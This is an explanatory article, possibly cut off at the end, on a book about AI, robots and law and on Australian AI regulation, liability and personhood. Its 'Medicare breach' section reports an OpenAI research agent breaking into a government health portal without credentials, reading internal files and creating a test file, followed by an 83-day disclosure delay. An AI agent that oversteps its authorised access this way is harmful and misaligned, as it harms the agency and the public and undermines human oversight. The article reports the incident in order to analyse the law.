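# "Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law" by Michael Guihot and Lyria Bennett Moses

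## The book, its authors and its two editions

The legal publisher LexisNexis published the first edition of Michael Guihot and Lyria Bennett Moses's *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law* in April 2020 and a revised second edition in August 2025. According to the publisher's description, the authors explain how existing law, such as contract and criminal law, applies to AI and robots, and explore where the law needs general reform or new rules specific to the technology. The book focuses on Australia and draws comparisons with other jurisdictions.

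The publisher recommends the book to legal practitioners, regulators, academics and students. In the review *Michael Guihot and Lyria Bennett Moses (2020)*, Nicholas Korpela (2021) thought the authors had written the book with law students in mind. In SCL's *Book Review* (2022), Darren Grayson Chng found most of the language simple enough for people with no legal training.

### The authors

Guihot is an associate professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) who worked in commercial law before turning to AI. According to an older QUT staff profile, *Dr Michael Guihot*, he was a senior associate at a national law firm in Sydney from 1999 to 2006, then in-house counsel for a global alcohol manufacturer, where he specialised in competition law, intellectual property and compliance. He started his own commercial firm in 2007 and joined QUT in 2015. His doctorate was on cross-border insolvency.

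He began working on AI in 2016, when he and several colleagues won a seed grant to review how governments might regulate it. He presented the results in April 2017 at the We Robot conference at Yale Law School. The article that followed, Guihot, Matthew and Suzor's *Nudging Robots* (2017), is about how regulators can work with the AI industry and deal with the greatest risks first. At about the same time, he was preparing a university subject for 2018 with the working title "Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law", which later became the book's title. In his later profile, QUT's *Associate Professor Michael Guihot*, he describes an interest in power, including the power that technology companies hold over the people who use their products.

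Bennett Moses is a professor at UNSW Sydney who had been writing about law and technological change for more than a decade when the first edition appeared. According to her staff page, UNSW's *Professor Lyria Bennett Moses*, she studied law and mathematics at UNSW, where she won the University Medal in pure mathematics, and then took a doctorate in law at Columbia University. Richard Graham says in the podcast episode *Prof. Lyria Bennett Moses* that her dissertation was about the impact of technological change on law. Her research starts from the general question of what sorts of legal problems arise when technology changes and how legal systems deal with them. She also studies the difficulties of treating "technology" as a thing to regulate. She directed the UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research centre, and in 2024 she became Head of the School of Law, Society and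 Criminology, as UNSW announced in *Lyria Bennett Moses to lead School of Law Society Criminology* (2024).

### The pacing problem, soft law and technology-neutral rules

Much of the debate about AI and law begins with the complaint that the law changes more slowly than technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018) takes its definition from Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes mostly welcomed the difference in speed, but most scholars in the field worry about it. Bennett Moses took up the complaint in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), noting that technological change often causes legal problems, although some technologies produce no litigation.

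The word "gap" can mislead when existing law already applies. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, for example, negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, already covers the company that runs the robot, just as it covers a bicycle courier. It may still be hard to establish what reasonable care required, or which of several companies failed to take it, but that is a different problem from having no law, and it has different remedies. By Chng's account, Guihot and Bennett Moses object in the book that people who complain about law failing to keep pace with technology gloss over how rarely a technology is unregulated. Chng agreed, and added that an industry's regulator can sometimes amend its own regulations, or take a softer approach, while the government works out a longer-term response.

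That softer approach usually means soft law: codes, standards and ethical principles that guide conduct but that courts do not enforce as law. Soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, which makes it attractive when technology is changing fast. But nobody has to follow it, and a principle such as "fairness" may give an engineer very little guidance on what to build. Bennett Moses has worked on this vagueness in particular. Standards Australia, the national standards body, describes her work in its profile *Lyria Bennett Moses* as an effort to get from vague ethics principles to concrete controls. A principle or standard stops being soft law when a parliament writes it into a statute.

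Lawyers also distinguish binding rules by what triggers them. Technology-specific regulation applies when someone uses a particular technology, as a statute requiring a licence for facial recognition would. Technology-neutral law, such as negligence, applies to conduct or harm whatever the tool. A specific rule can make people's legal position clear, but lawmakers have to define the technology, and the definition may become outdated. A neutral rule tends to last longer, but it leaves some doubt about how it applies to a new machine until a court decides a case.

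Outside the book, Bennett Moses has leaned towards neutral rules. In a talk summarised in the University of Sydney's *Lyria Bennett Moses*, she proposed starting from the values that people want to preserve, such as fairness and accountability, instead of from technical categories such as AI. In an interview, the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Featured Fellow*, she asked whether Australia should have an AI Act as Europe does or reform the wider law, for example by fixing discrimination law so that it covers human, machine and hybrid decisions. The book seems to lean the same way. Korpela understood the authors to argue that lawmakers need not always wait for a technology and then react, since they can write a law broadly enough to cover later versions. He noted an exception for the laws on big data and surveillance, which need constant checking to see whether they still work.

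### The eleven chapters

Chng suggested that readers treat the nine chapters between the introduction and the conclusion as papers on separate topics. The chapters appear below in the order of the first edition.

Chapter 1, "The Technological Landscape", introduces the technical vocabulary, with some history of each concept and examples of its use. The authors also try to clear up common misunderstandings about AI. Korpela suspected that some of these were deliberate, because vendors falsely market products as containing AI. Chapter 2, "AI, Robotics and Norm Building", covers harmful uses, such as deliberate misuse and government surveillance, and then ethical principles and how they become law. In Korpela's reading, the authors value ethical rules but give priority to enforceable rights and to regulation fit for its purpose. Chapter 3 introduces theories of how to regulate technology and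 discusses the pacing problem.

The next six chapters are mostly about particular areas of law. Chapter 4 covers tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), contract, criminal law and personal property. Chapter 5 is an overview of concerns about automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes or largely determines a decision about a person. Chapter 6, on privacy, ranges from the collection and sharing of data to its use in election campaigns, policing and national security. It ends with the question of who owns data. Chng reports that Guihot and Bennett Moses think the concept of ownership does not suit data well, because Australian law does not recognise property rights in data.

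Chapter 7 covers liability and insurance, and chapter 8 covers competition and consumer law. Chapter 9 is about the future of work, which the publisher lists among the most critical areas that AI and robots affect. Chng wrote one short sentence about the chapter, and Korpela did not mention it.

Chapter 10, "Targeted Regulation", covers rules written for particular technologies, including rules on automated processing, bots, AI and autonomous weapons. Chapter 11 is the conclusion.

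### What changed in 2025

The second edition (Guihot and Bennett Moses, 2025) has the same eleven chapter titles as the first. According to the publisher's description, it adds a discussion of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) and a longer treatment of threats to privacy. It also outlines the EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, and the risk-based framework that the Australian government had proposed. The description now lists intellectual property among the bodies of law covered. Neither the 2020 description nor Chng's summary of chapter 4 mentions it, so this material is probably new or at least much expanded.

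Timing explains much of this. The first edition came out more than two years before the public release of ChatGPT and a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. There were far fewer AI rules to describe in early 2020.

The main structural change is that "Targeted Regulation" has moved from chapter 10 to chapter 4, pushing each of the six chapters in between back one place. In the first edition, readers went through privacy, liability, consumer law and other topics before reaching the rules aimed at AI. In the second, those rules come straight after the theory of regulation, so readers have both in mind when they reach the existing law. In his review of the first edition, Chng wondered whether the theory in chapter 3 should have come after chapter 10, which set out the modes of regulation. The new edition puts the two chapters side by side, with the theory still first, though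 there is no evidence that his review prompted the change.

The catalogue of the Supreme Court Library Queensland lists the first edition at 235 pages and the second at 536. The first figure seems too low, so it is unclear how much the book grew. Korpela's citations suggest that the first two chapters alone ran to about page 88, and he cites page 197 for the authors' remarks on big data and surveillance law, which appear to belong to chapter 6. If the first edition ended at page 235, the rest of that chapter and five more would have to fit into 38 pages.

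Booksellers' shipping weights also suggest that the book more likely grew by a little over half than more than doubled in length. The Nile lists the 2020 edition at one kilogram, and Bookswagon lists the 2025 edition at 1.6 kilograms. If both editions use the same paper, a kilogram is roughly 360 pages, including front matter. This is a crude measure, and the weights may be rounded.

Sources also give different dates for the first edition. Bennett Moses's own publication list, UNSW's *Select Publications*, has 2021, and the details printed under Chng's review give 30 March 2021. The bookseller Angus & Robertson has 19 April 2020. The 2020 date is the better one, because the ISBN under Chng's review is the same as the 2020 book's, and the blurb at another bookseller, Readings, refers to a review from August 2020.

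### What the reviewers made of it

Korpela and Chng reviewed the first edition. Korpela's review was published in November 2021 in *Law, Technology and Humans*. He is a lawyer who gave QUT as his affiliation. The journal belongs to QUT, and Bennett Moses is now on its editorial board. He was therefore close to the authors, though that doesn't make his opinion wrong. Chng's review, published ten months later on the website of the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British body, is less enthusiastic.

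Korpela called the book a comprehensive introduction and praised its detailed discussion of legal theory and its overview of current Australian law. He recommended it to students and practitioners as a point of reference, and to interested members of the public. Chng liked the plain language and thought much of the content would be useful outside Australia, because the authors bring in Australian statutes and cases only where an issue depends on them.

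Korpela and Chng both complained that the book lacks depth. Korpela wrote that a book on so many topics could not offer the intricate debate of a journal article. Chng said this lack of depth affects every topic, and his best example is the section on turning ethical principles into law. The book covers this subject in two paragraphs, though he had seen little written about it elsewhere. He advised specialists to borrow a copy before deciding whether to buy one, which is reasonable given the paperback's recommended price of $105.

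How much this matters depends on the reader. A broad survey can show a lawyer who has never dealt with an automated system which areas of law are relevant, but a lawyer with a dispute over a particular robot will soon need another source. Korpela also objects that the book has no case studies or practice questions with which students could test what they had learned, an omission that is harder to excuse in a book for students. Much of the new material in the publisher's description of the second edition consists of further topics, such as generative AI and the EU AI Act, so the extra pages may have added more breadth than depth.

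## Existing law, law reform or rules aimed at AI

### The order of response

Guihot and Bennett Moses want lawyers to begin with existing law. According to Korpela, they argue for actively using it to protect people's rights and balance competing interests, and for reforming it when it no longer gives the protection lawmakers intended. The chapter on "Targeted Regulation" covers a further response, writing rules for a particular technology. Neither Korpela nor Chng mentions a test for when lawmakers should move from one response to the next.

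If a delivery robot knocked down a pedestrian, a court would apply negligence law. If injured pedestrians kept losing their cases because they could not find out what the software had done, a parliament might give everyone hurt by a complex machine better access to its records. A speed limit for delivery robots on footpaths would make sense if that reform failed, or if the danger was unique to these robots.

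This order works only if some existing law usually applies, which is the book's answer to the pacing problem. Bennett Moses made the same point in a 2025 episode of the podcast *Technology and Security*. Selling a new device creates a contract, the law on the sale of goods may apply, and zoning rules may limit where people can use the device. She also said that people assume each new technology changes everything and requires something completely different. They rarely look back at the railways, although much of the law on companies and civil wrongs grew out of problems the railways caused.

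That is a good answer to anyone who thinks no law applies to AI, but a weaker one to someone who says the law works badly or that nobody enforces it. Bennett Moses accepts the second complaint, which is why she wants to fix discrimination law.

Guihot and Bennett Moses give ethical principles a smaller role than enforceable rights. Korpela reports their observation that enthusiasm for innovation can make people reluctant to constrain a technology or to think ahead about its harmful uses. An enforceable right does not depend on a developer's willingness, because the person who holds it can complain to a regulator or go to court. Chng's complaint about the book's two paragraphs on turning principles into law is serious because the preference for enforceable rights depends on that step.

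Scholars from Bennett Moses's research centre and a UNSW business school group made more specific proposals in UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to a federal consultation. They suggested that statutes that let officials rely on computer systems to make decisions should also set requirements for those systems, in line with ethical principles that are currently unenforceable. Official guidance could name an international standard and treat compliance with it as compliance with the law. They also wanted the government to include values such as fairness in its purchasing rules. They expected this to achieve significantly more than ethical principles.

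### Why "AI" is usually the wrong target

Bennett Moses has been writing about the problems with "technology" as a regulatory target since at least 2013, when she published an article with that phrase in its title. The UNSW Allens Hub submission cites the article and summarises its reasoning. The submission is joint work, so the wording may not be hers, but she made much the same argument herself in the podcast.

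"Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law" argues that a rule should match the problem lawmakers want to solve. Defining a technology and regulating it is useful only where the problem and the technology coincide, and with AI they seldom do. People faked photographs long before deepfakes, and they can write and spread disinformation without AI. A programmer could write a few lines of ordinary code that urge self-harm whenever a user types certain words. The errors of Robodebt, the Australian government's unlawful debt-recovery scheme, also came from explicit programming.

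If regulators deal with these harms only where someone uses an "AI system", they will miss the same harms caused by other means. A definition of AI can also be too narrow. The scholars pointed out that the one in the government's 2023 discussion paper would have left out expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists and, if badly programmed, can give false answers just as ChatGPT can.

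Guihot and Bennett Moses concluded that most of the work should go into updating privacy, discrimination, consumer and administrative law so that each achieves its purpose whatever tool people use. They preferred the selective changes to existing laws proposed in a Swiss position paper to the EU's approach.

Human cloning is Guihot and Bennett Moses's main example of a problem that does coincide with a technology. Australia banned particular techniques for producing human clones because the ethical concerns were about those techniques, so the law had to define them. A ban on clones themselves would have outlawed one of every pair of identical twins. Their other examples are weapons that make "kill" decisions and mass biometric identification. They also suggest bans in some settings where AI would replace careful human judgement, such as the work of judges and juries.

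This argument works best against a single definition of AI that covers everything from chatbots to credit scoring, but it is less convincing about scale. The scholars accepted that AI can speed up disinformation but noted that disinformation does not require it. A technology may still deserve its own rules if it makes an old harm much easier to cause or more frequent. In the podcast, Bennett Moses mentioned road rules as a kind of technology regulation that nobody thinks of that way. Horses and carts injured people too, yet parliaments required licences for drivers of motor vehicles, and those rules have lasted for more than a century.

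Updating general law is also slow. The Attorney-General's Department reviewed the Privacy Act from 2020 to 2022, and parliament passed some changes in 2024. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, the consultant Neely (2026) notes that the government was still releasing draft privacy legislation in 2026.

### Guihot's case for working with industry

Guihot has been more concerned with who can regulate. In "Nudging Robots", he and his colleagues argued that AI regulation had become decentred, meaning that governments no longer simply issued commands and that industry had taken the lead, regulating itself through soft law. Governments' resources were dwindling while technology companies grew more powerful, and public bodies were finding it harder to control how those companies developed AI.

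The article proposes two steps. Governments first set expectations and send signals to developers, which Guihot and his colleagues call "nudging". Regulators then take part in the industry and learn how it works, because they cannot rank risks they do not understand. This knowledge lets them sort AI applications by risk and regulate the most dangerous ones first. To help them start, the article includes an initial classification drawn from the existing literature. The aim is to act before harm occurs, whereas a negligence claim usually comes afterwards.

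A minister could announce that she expects developers to test whether their models can hack into computers, and that she will legislate if they do not. The announcement would cost almost nothing and could be made within a day, but it would influence companies only if they believed the threat or cared about their reputation. A regulator that works closely with industry may see only what companies choose to show it, and may eventually come to share their view of the risks.

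QUT lists the 2019 article "Coherence in technology law" among Guihot's publications. Lawyers generally call the law coherent when its rules fit together and follow common principles. A concern for coherence tends to favour adapting general law, since separate rules for each technology can give the same conduct different legal consequences depending on the tool.

The bookseller Akademika lists Guihot's 2025 chapter, "Control, influence, and manipulation: AI has a power problem", in the contents of a research handbook on AI law. "Nudging Robots" had already identified power as part of the problem. His research now also covers AI's potential to reshape existing power structures.

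### Where the two authors differ

"Nudging Robots" describes AI development as largely unregulated. Three years later, in the book, Guihot and Bennett Moses objected to such descriptions. The two positions are compatible, because the article is about control over development, while the book's reply to the pacing problem is about whether any law applies at all. In 2017, an AI company had to honour its contracts and take reasonable care, but no public body routinely checked its systems before release.

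Guihot and Bennett Moses differ more clearly over where to begin. Guihot and his colleagues treated the development of AI as the thing to regulate, while Bennett Moses starts with a problem and asks which laws fail to solve it. Their proposals may be more alike in practice, because a regulator who ranks police facial recognition above film recommendations is already thinking about harm more than technology. Neither author would leave matters to soft law, and both want government to have more expertise.

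The difference between Bennett Moses and Guihot is one of emphasis, and it matters most when a government decides how to spend its money. Bennett Moses's reform programme would leave much of the enforcement to the agencies that already deal with privacy, discrimination and consumer law. Guihot's proposal seems to need people who know the AI industry well, and placing them in every agency would be expensive.

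### The EU AI Act and Australia's change of course

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known example of the approach that Bennett Moses criticises. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products.

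The high-risk list consists largely of uses, so European lawmakers had particular problems in mind. But the duties apply only to tools that meet the Act's definition of AI, and the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. An employer could therefore avoid the Act, though not discrimination law, by using a crude points formula to reject the same applicants an AI tool would. The Act is closer to what Guihot and his colleagues wanted in placing the heaviest duties on the greatest risks, but it relies more on commands and fines than on signals.

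Australia moved towards the European model in 2024. According to a briefing by the Parliament of Australia's library, the government published a voluntary standard in August with ten guardrails, including testing, transparency and meaningful human oversight. A month later it proposed making very similar guardrails mandatory in high-risk settings. The key addition was that developers would have to assess a system's compliance before deployment. In November a Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation on high-risk uses across the whole economy. Bennett Moses thought this plan for "high risk" AI made the same mistake as the EU's. She also told the podcast's host that governments were doing "not terribly well" at putting human needs ahead of technology.

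The government then changed course and left the mandatory guardrails out of its National AI Plan of December 2025. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that each regulator would keep responsibility for its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and share its findings. The government repeated the point about established laws in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

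This was close to the book's first step and to Bennett Moses's position, but other scholars thought it was not enough. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) called the plan little more than "a single dot point" and noted that the government had scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

Some existing regulators did act. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) describes how the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and retirement funds, reviewed their use of AI. It found that these institutions were struggling to keep their security practices up to date with AI threats and relied too much on outside AI vendors. It threatened enforcement without needing an AI statute. But it does not supervise the companies that develop the most advanced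 AI.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese declared an end to what FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) calls the government's case-by-case approach. He promised an Office of AI in his own department, which the opposition dismissed as more bureaucracy. A week later Carolino (2026) reported in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* that the government's safety priorities included those two measures as well as privacy, workplace safety and automated decision-making. Much of the work was therefore still reform of general law.

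### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

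The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence of access to patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, but it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay, but the government was also slow to pass on the news.

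Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the UNSW scientist Toby Walsh said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." OpenAI said that the breach was not intentional. Intent matters under existing law because the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. It is hard to prove either if nobody at the company told the agent to break in or knew that it had. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

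The breach raises a problem for the view that existing law is usually enough, because a law against hacking covered the portal but may not have covered the company responsible. The breach also supports the diagnosis in "Nudging Robots". The government did not know that an AI agent had entered its system until the company chose to disclose it, and the voluntary standard of 2024 did not lead to a prompt warning.

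### The rules planned for 2027

The government was already preparing AI-specific laws when it announced the breach in September, and the incident made them more urgent. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory duties for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to strengthen security, accept independent evaluations by the AI Safety Institute, publish safety frameworks and report incidents promptly. The regulator could impose significant penalties.

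Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider reforms to criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Lawmakers would be adapting a familiar type of offence to AI, as Australia has had a similar one since 2024 for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

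The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that laws must "keep pace with the technology", which is close to the usual wording of the pacing problem. But the plans are narrower than his phrase suggests, because they concern an AI system that chooses its own target and method of attack. Since that problem is closely tied to the technology, the plans seem to meet Bennett Moses's test better than the 2024 proposal, which covered high-risk AI in general. For example, recent Australian laws already require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times, but the planned duty to report would fall on the company whose AI carried out the intrusion.

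Lawmakers will still have to define a frontier model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. That threshold will become less useful as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, and the Act allows the European Commission to change it. Australia could similarly put the threshold in regulations, which ministers can amend more quickly than a statute.

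None of the planned duties was law at the start of December 2026. Neely expects the government to legislate its national AI standards in early 2027. The first proposals, from a September consultation paper, cover large data centres and safety conditions for training frontier models. Neely describes the result as a series of AI obligations, each with its own timetable, rather than a single AI law. Together with the draft bills on privacy and a digital duty of care, these planned standards mean Australia is pursuing all three of the book's responses at once.

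The worry Guihot and his colleagues have about resources also applies to the new regulator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test the models and investigate incidents, and how the government would know they were capable of the work.

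## Liability, insurance and legal personhood

Guihot and Bennett Moses cover the law on harm caused by machines across their chapters on general law such as tort and contract, on liability and insurance, and on competition and consumer law. A lawyer handling an accident would need to read all three, because one collision can lead to a negligence claim, a consumer law claim and a dispute with an insurer. Neither the publisher's description nor the review on the SCL website gives their conclusions on these topics, but current Australian law settles many of the questions the topics raise.

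### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a retailer sends a delivery robot along a Sydney footpath. One company built the robot, and another supplied its navigation software, which learned to recognise obstacles from street video instead of following rules that programmers wrote. The software fails to recognise a woman under a large umbrella as a person, and the robot knocks her down and breaks her wrist.

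If she sues in negligence, she must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which should be easy. A business that runs machines among pedestrians must take reasonable care not to injure them, and manufacturers owe a similar duty to people their products could foreseeably hurt.

She must then prove a breach of that duty. Under section 5B of the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002, she must show that the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken precautions against it. The court weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of the precautions and the social value of the activity. Anyone could foresee that a robot might fail to notice a pedestrian, so the retailer could not fully answer her claim by saying that nobody predicted the mistake about the umbrella. But she still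 has to name a precaution that the retailer should have taken. Her best argument may be about the robot's speed rather than its software, since the retailer could have made it travel at walking pace in the rain.

Causation is harder to prove. Section 5D requires the negligence to have been a necessary condition of the harm, and section 5E puts the burden of proof on the injured person. If she argues that the developer should have tested the software more in wet weather, she must show that further tests would probably have revealed the problem and led to a change that prevented the collision. Learned software may have no faulty line of code. She would need the robot's records, which the companies she is suing probably hold, and an expert to interpret them.

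Having several suppliers makes this worse, because the retailer can blame the software, the software developer can blame a dirty camera and the manufacturer can blame poor maintenance. In New South Wales, the rules that limit each wrongdoer's liability to its share of the blame do not apply to personal injury, so she can recover the full amount from any company whose negligence caused the injury and leave it to pursue the others. But she still has to prove that at least one of them was negligent. If each company took reasonable care and the accident came from an interaction that none of them could reasonably have discovered, her claim fails. She also cannot hold the retailer liable for the robot as if it were a careless employee, because an employee has to be a person.

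### The maker's liability for a safety defect

The Australian Consumer Law, the national consumer protection statute, gives her another way to claim. Under section 138, a manufacturer that supplies goods in trade or commerce is liable if a safety defect in them injures someone. She does not have to be the buyer or prove carelessness. The law firm Maurice Blackburn describes this liability as strict, meaning the manufacturer has to pay unless it establishes one of the defences in section 142.

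The robot is clearly "goods", which section 2 expressly defines to include computer software. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) discusses a 2016 case against the games company Valve, in which the Federal Court treated software supplied online as goods. Data that a computer cannot run as a program may fall outside the definition. This could matter for learned software, because much of what it has learned consists of numbers that another program reads. A court would probably treat the numbers inside a robot as part of the robot. The answer is less clear if the navigation system runs on a remote server and the developer sells access to it, because that looks more like a service, which section 138 does not cover.

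Under section 9, goods have a safety defect if they are not as safe as "persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers how the manufacturer marketed the goods, what warnings it gave, how people might reasonably use them and when it supplied them. People are probably entitled to expect a footpath robot to detect a pedestrian with an umbrella, but perhaps not to avoid someone who jumps from behind a parked van. *Product liability*, a guide by the regulator Product Safety Australia, explains that an older model is not necessarily defective just because newer ones have better safety features. If the developer fixed the umbrella problem a week after the accident, the fix alone would not prove the pedestrian's case.

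She also has some protection if the manufacturer is overseas or unknown. Under section 7, an importer counts as the manufacturer if the actual manufacturer has no place of business in Australia. Section 147 lets her ask a supplier to identify an unknown manufacturer, and a supplier that fails to do so within 30 days can itself be treated as the manufacturer. However, if the retailer had built the robots for its own use, it would never have supplied them to anyone, so section 138 would probably not apply to it and she would have to rely on negligence.

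The defence most relevant to learned software is that the state of scientific or technical knowledge at the time of supply did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Tsui (2013), in *The State of the Art Defence*, wrote that Australian legal analysis had often neglected it. In submissions to the Australian Treasury, some people feared that a developer could escape liability by saying it had not predicted a particular output. The Treasury replied that the developer's own ignorance is not enough, because the developer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect. That test is demanding, but it leaves open how specifically a court would define the defect. Engineers already know that learned software sometimes fails in unfamiliar conditions, so the defence fails if the defect is defined that broadly. The developer has a better chance if the court defines the defect as a particular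 mistake, such as one about umbrellas in the rain.

A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. This works for a ladder, which leaves the maker's control once sold, but less well for a robot that receives monthly software updates from its maker. An update could introduce a defect a year after the sale, and the manufacturer could still use the defence.

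### The Treasury review and the new European rules

The Treasury noticed this problem in its review, which took submissions in late 2024. It found the Australian Consumer Law generally well suited to AI and suggested only modest changes: clearer definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer", and possibly an amendment to the time-of-supply defence for products that manufacturers continue to control. It rejected a separate category of "digital products" because many devices combine hardware, software and services, and a third category could make them harder to classify. In the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government promised to consult the states and make the changes "when appropriate".

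The Australian Treasury's review reached a position close to the book's preference for existing law, and most of its reasoning is sound. It is weakest on proof. A customer who only wants a refund or repair has to show that a product malfunctioned, not why, but someone seeking damages for an injury must also prove causation. Treasury accepted that opaque AI systems make this difficult, but it found insufficient evidence for changing the burden of proof and treated detailed consideration of the issue as outside its scope. It also acknowledged that courts have rarely considered some parts of the law. This lack of cases is poor evidence that injured people can prove their claims, because the cost of proof may keep them out of court.

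The review also cites Guihot on whether section 138 covers psychological harm. The Competition and Consumer Act, which contains the Australian Consumer Law, excludes mental impairment from its definition of personal injury unless the impairment is a recognised psychiatric illness. In a 2014 article, Guihot argued for a reading under which people might sometimes recover compensation for lesser mental harm from a defective product. According to the review, no court has applied these provisions to psychological harm. The question matters more for a chatbot that encourages self-harm than for a product that causes physical injury.

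The EU has done more than Australia to help injured people prove their claims. According to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Australian lawmakers closely modelled their safety defect rules on the original European Product Liability Directive. The EU has replaced that directive with Directive 2024/2853, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it through the cloud. Under article 9, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. Under article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence. The court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect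 or causal link is likely. The manufacturer may contest these presumptions.

In Europe, the injured pedestrian could therefore use the companies' control of the records against them. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from avoiding liability by arguing that the product was not defective when supplied, if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. It keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, although individual countries may remove that defence.

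The Australian Treasury listed the directive in an appendix, but its main discussion of proof was about another proposal, the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal. The Treasury concluded that Australians have similar protection to Europeans, and in some cases better. That is reasonable for refunds and repairs, which Australians can often claim for longer. But Europeans will have a clear advantage when they claim for an injury caused by software that nobody outside the company can inspect.

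### What insurance adds

If the retailer has public liability insurance, its insurer will probably defend the claim and pay any compensation, up to the policy's limit. But this insurance normally pays only when the insured business is legally liable, so the pedestrian still faces the problem of proof. The insurance helps her mainly by making money available if she wins. If the retailer has become insolvent, a 2017 New South Wales statute lets her ask the court for permission to sue the insurer directly.

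Owners of registered vehicles must have motor accident insurance that covers injuries to other people, and the New South Wales scheme pays some benefits regardless of who was at fault. A footpath robot may fall outside such schemes, depending on how each state defines a motor vehicle and on its registration rules. A parliament could extend such a scheme to delivery robots or create a similar one for them. Someone injured by a robot would then receive at least some money without having to explain the software, and the insurer could try to recover that money from whichever company was responsible.

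Insurers can also encourage caution by charging more for a robot with a poor safety record. This will be difficult at first because they have few past claims on which to base premiums, and they may exclude risks they don't understand.

### Whether a machine can own or owe

A robot cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in law. Neither edition of the book has a chapter on legal personhood, and the publisher's description and the two reviews do not mention it, so it is unclear whether or where Guihot and Bennett Moses discuss it.

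A parliament could change the robot's status. Chesterman (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that legal systems already recognise companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand as persons. They can also choose which rights and duties that status carries. Trezise therefore treats personhood as a spectrum in *Persona ex machina* and suggests a form of "quasi-personhood" for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

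The best argument for limited personhood is that it could get money to victims quickly. Each robot, or each class of robots, would be a legal person with its own fund, and a victim would claim against the fund without working out which company was to blame. The Australian law firm King & Wood Mallesons describes a version in which everyone who invests in and profits from AI pays a compulsory levy into a pool for victims. Spreading the cost this way would also make it less risky for a small company to develop a new product.

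Chesterman objects that all the benefit comes from the fund. A pool that pays victims is much like compulsory insurance, and a government can set one up without making the robot a person. Personhood would also give companies a reason to shift their risks to the machine. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026) gives the example of a carmaker arguing that its autonomous vehicle should pay the damages itself, which would be "an empty formality" if the vehicle owned nothing.

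Supporters could reply that the law should require every electronic person to hold enough money, just as it requires some businesses to hold capital or insurance, but this requirement would be equally useful without personhood. If the money ran out, making the robot separately liable could leave the victim worse off than she is now, unless she could still sue the companies behind it. King & Wood Mallesons reports that an expert group appointed by the European Commission also found personhood unnecessary for liability. Commerce doesn't require it either, because trading algorithms already make binding contracts on behalf of the people and companies that use them.

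### Whether a machine can be an inventor

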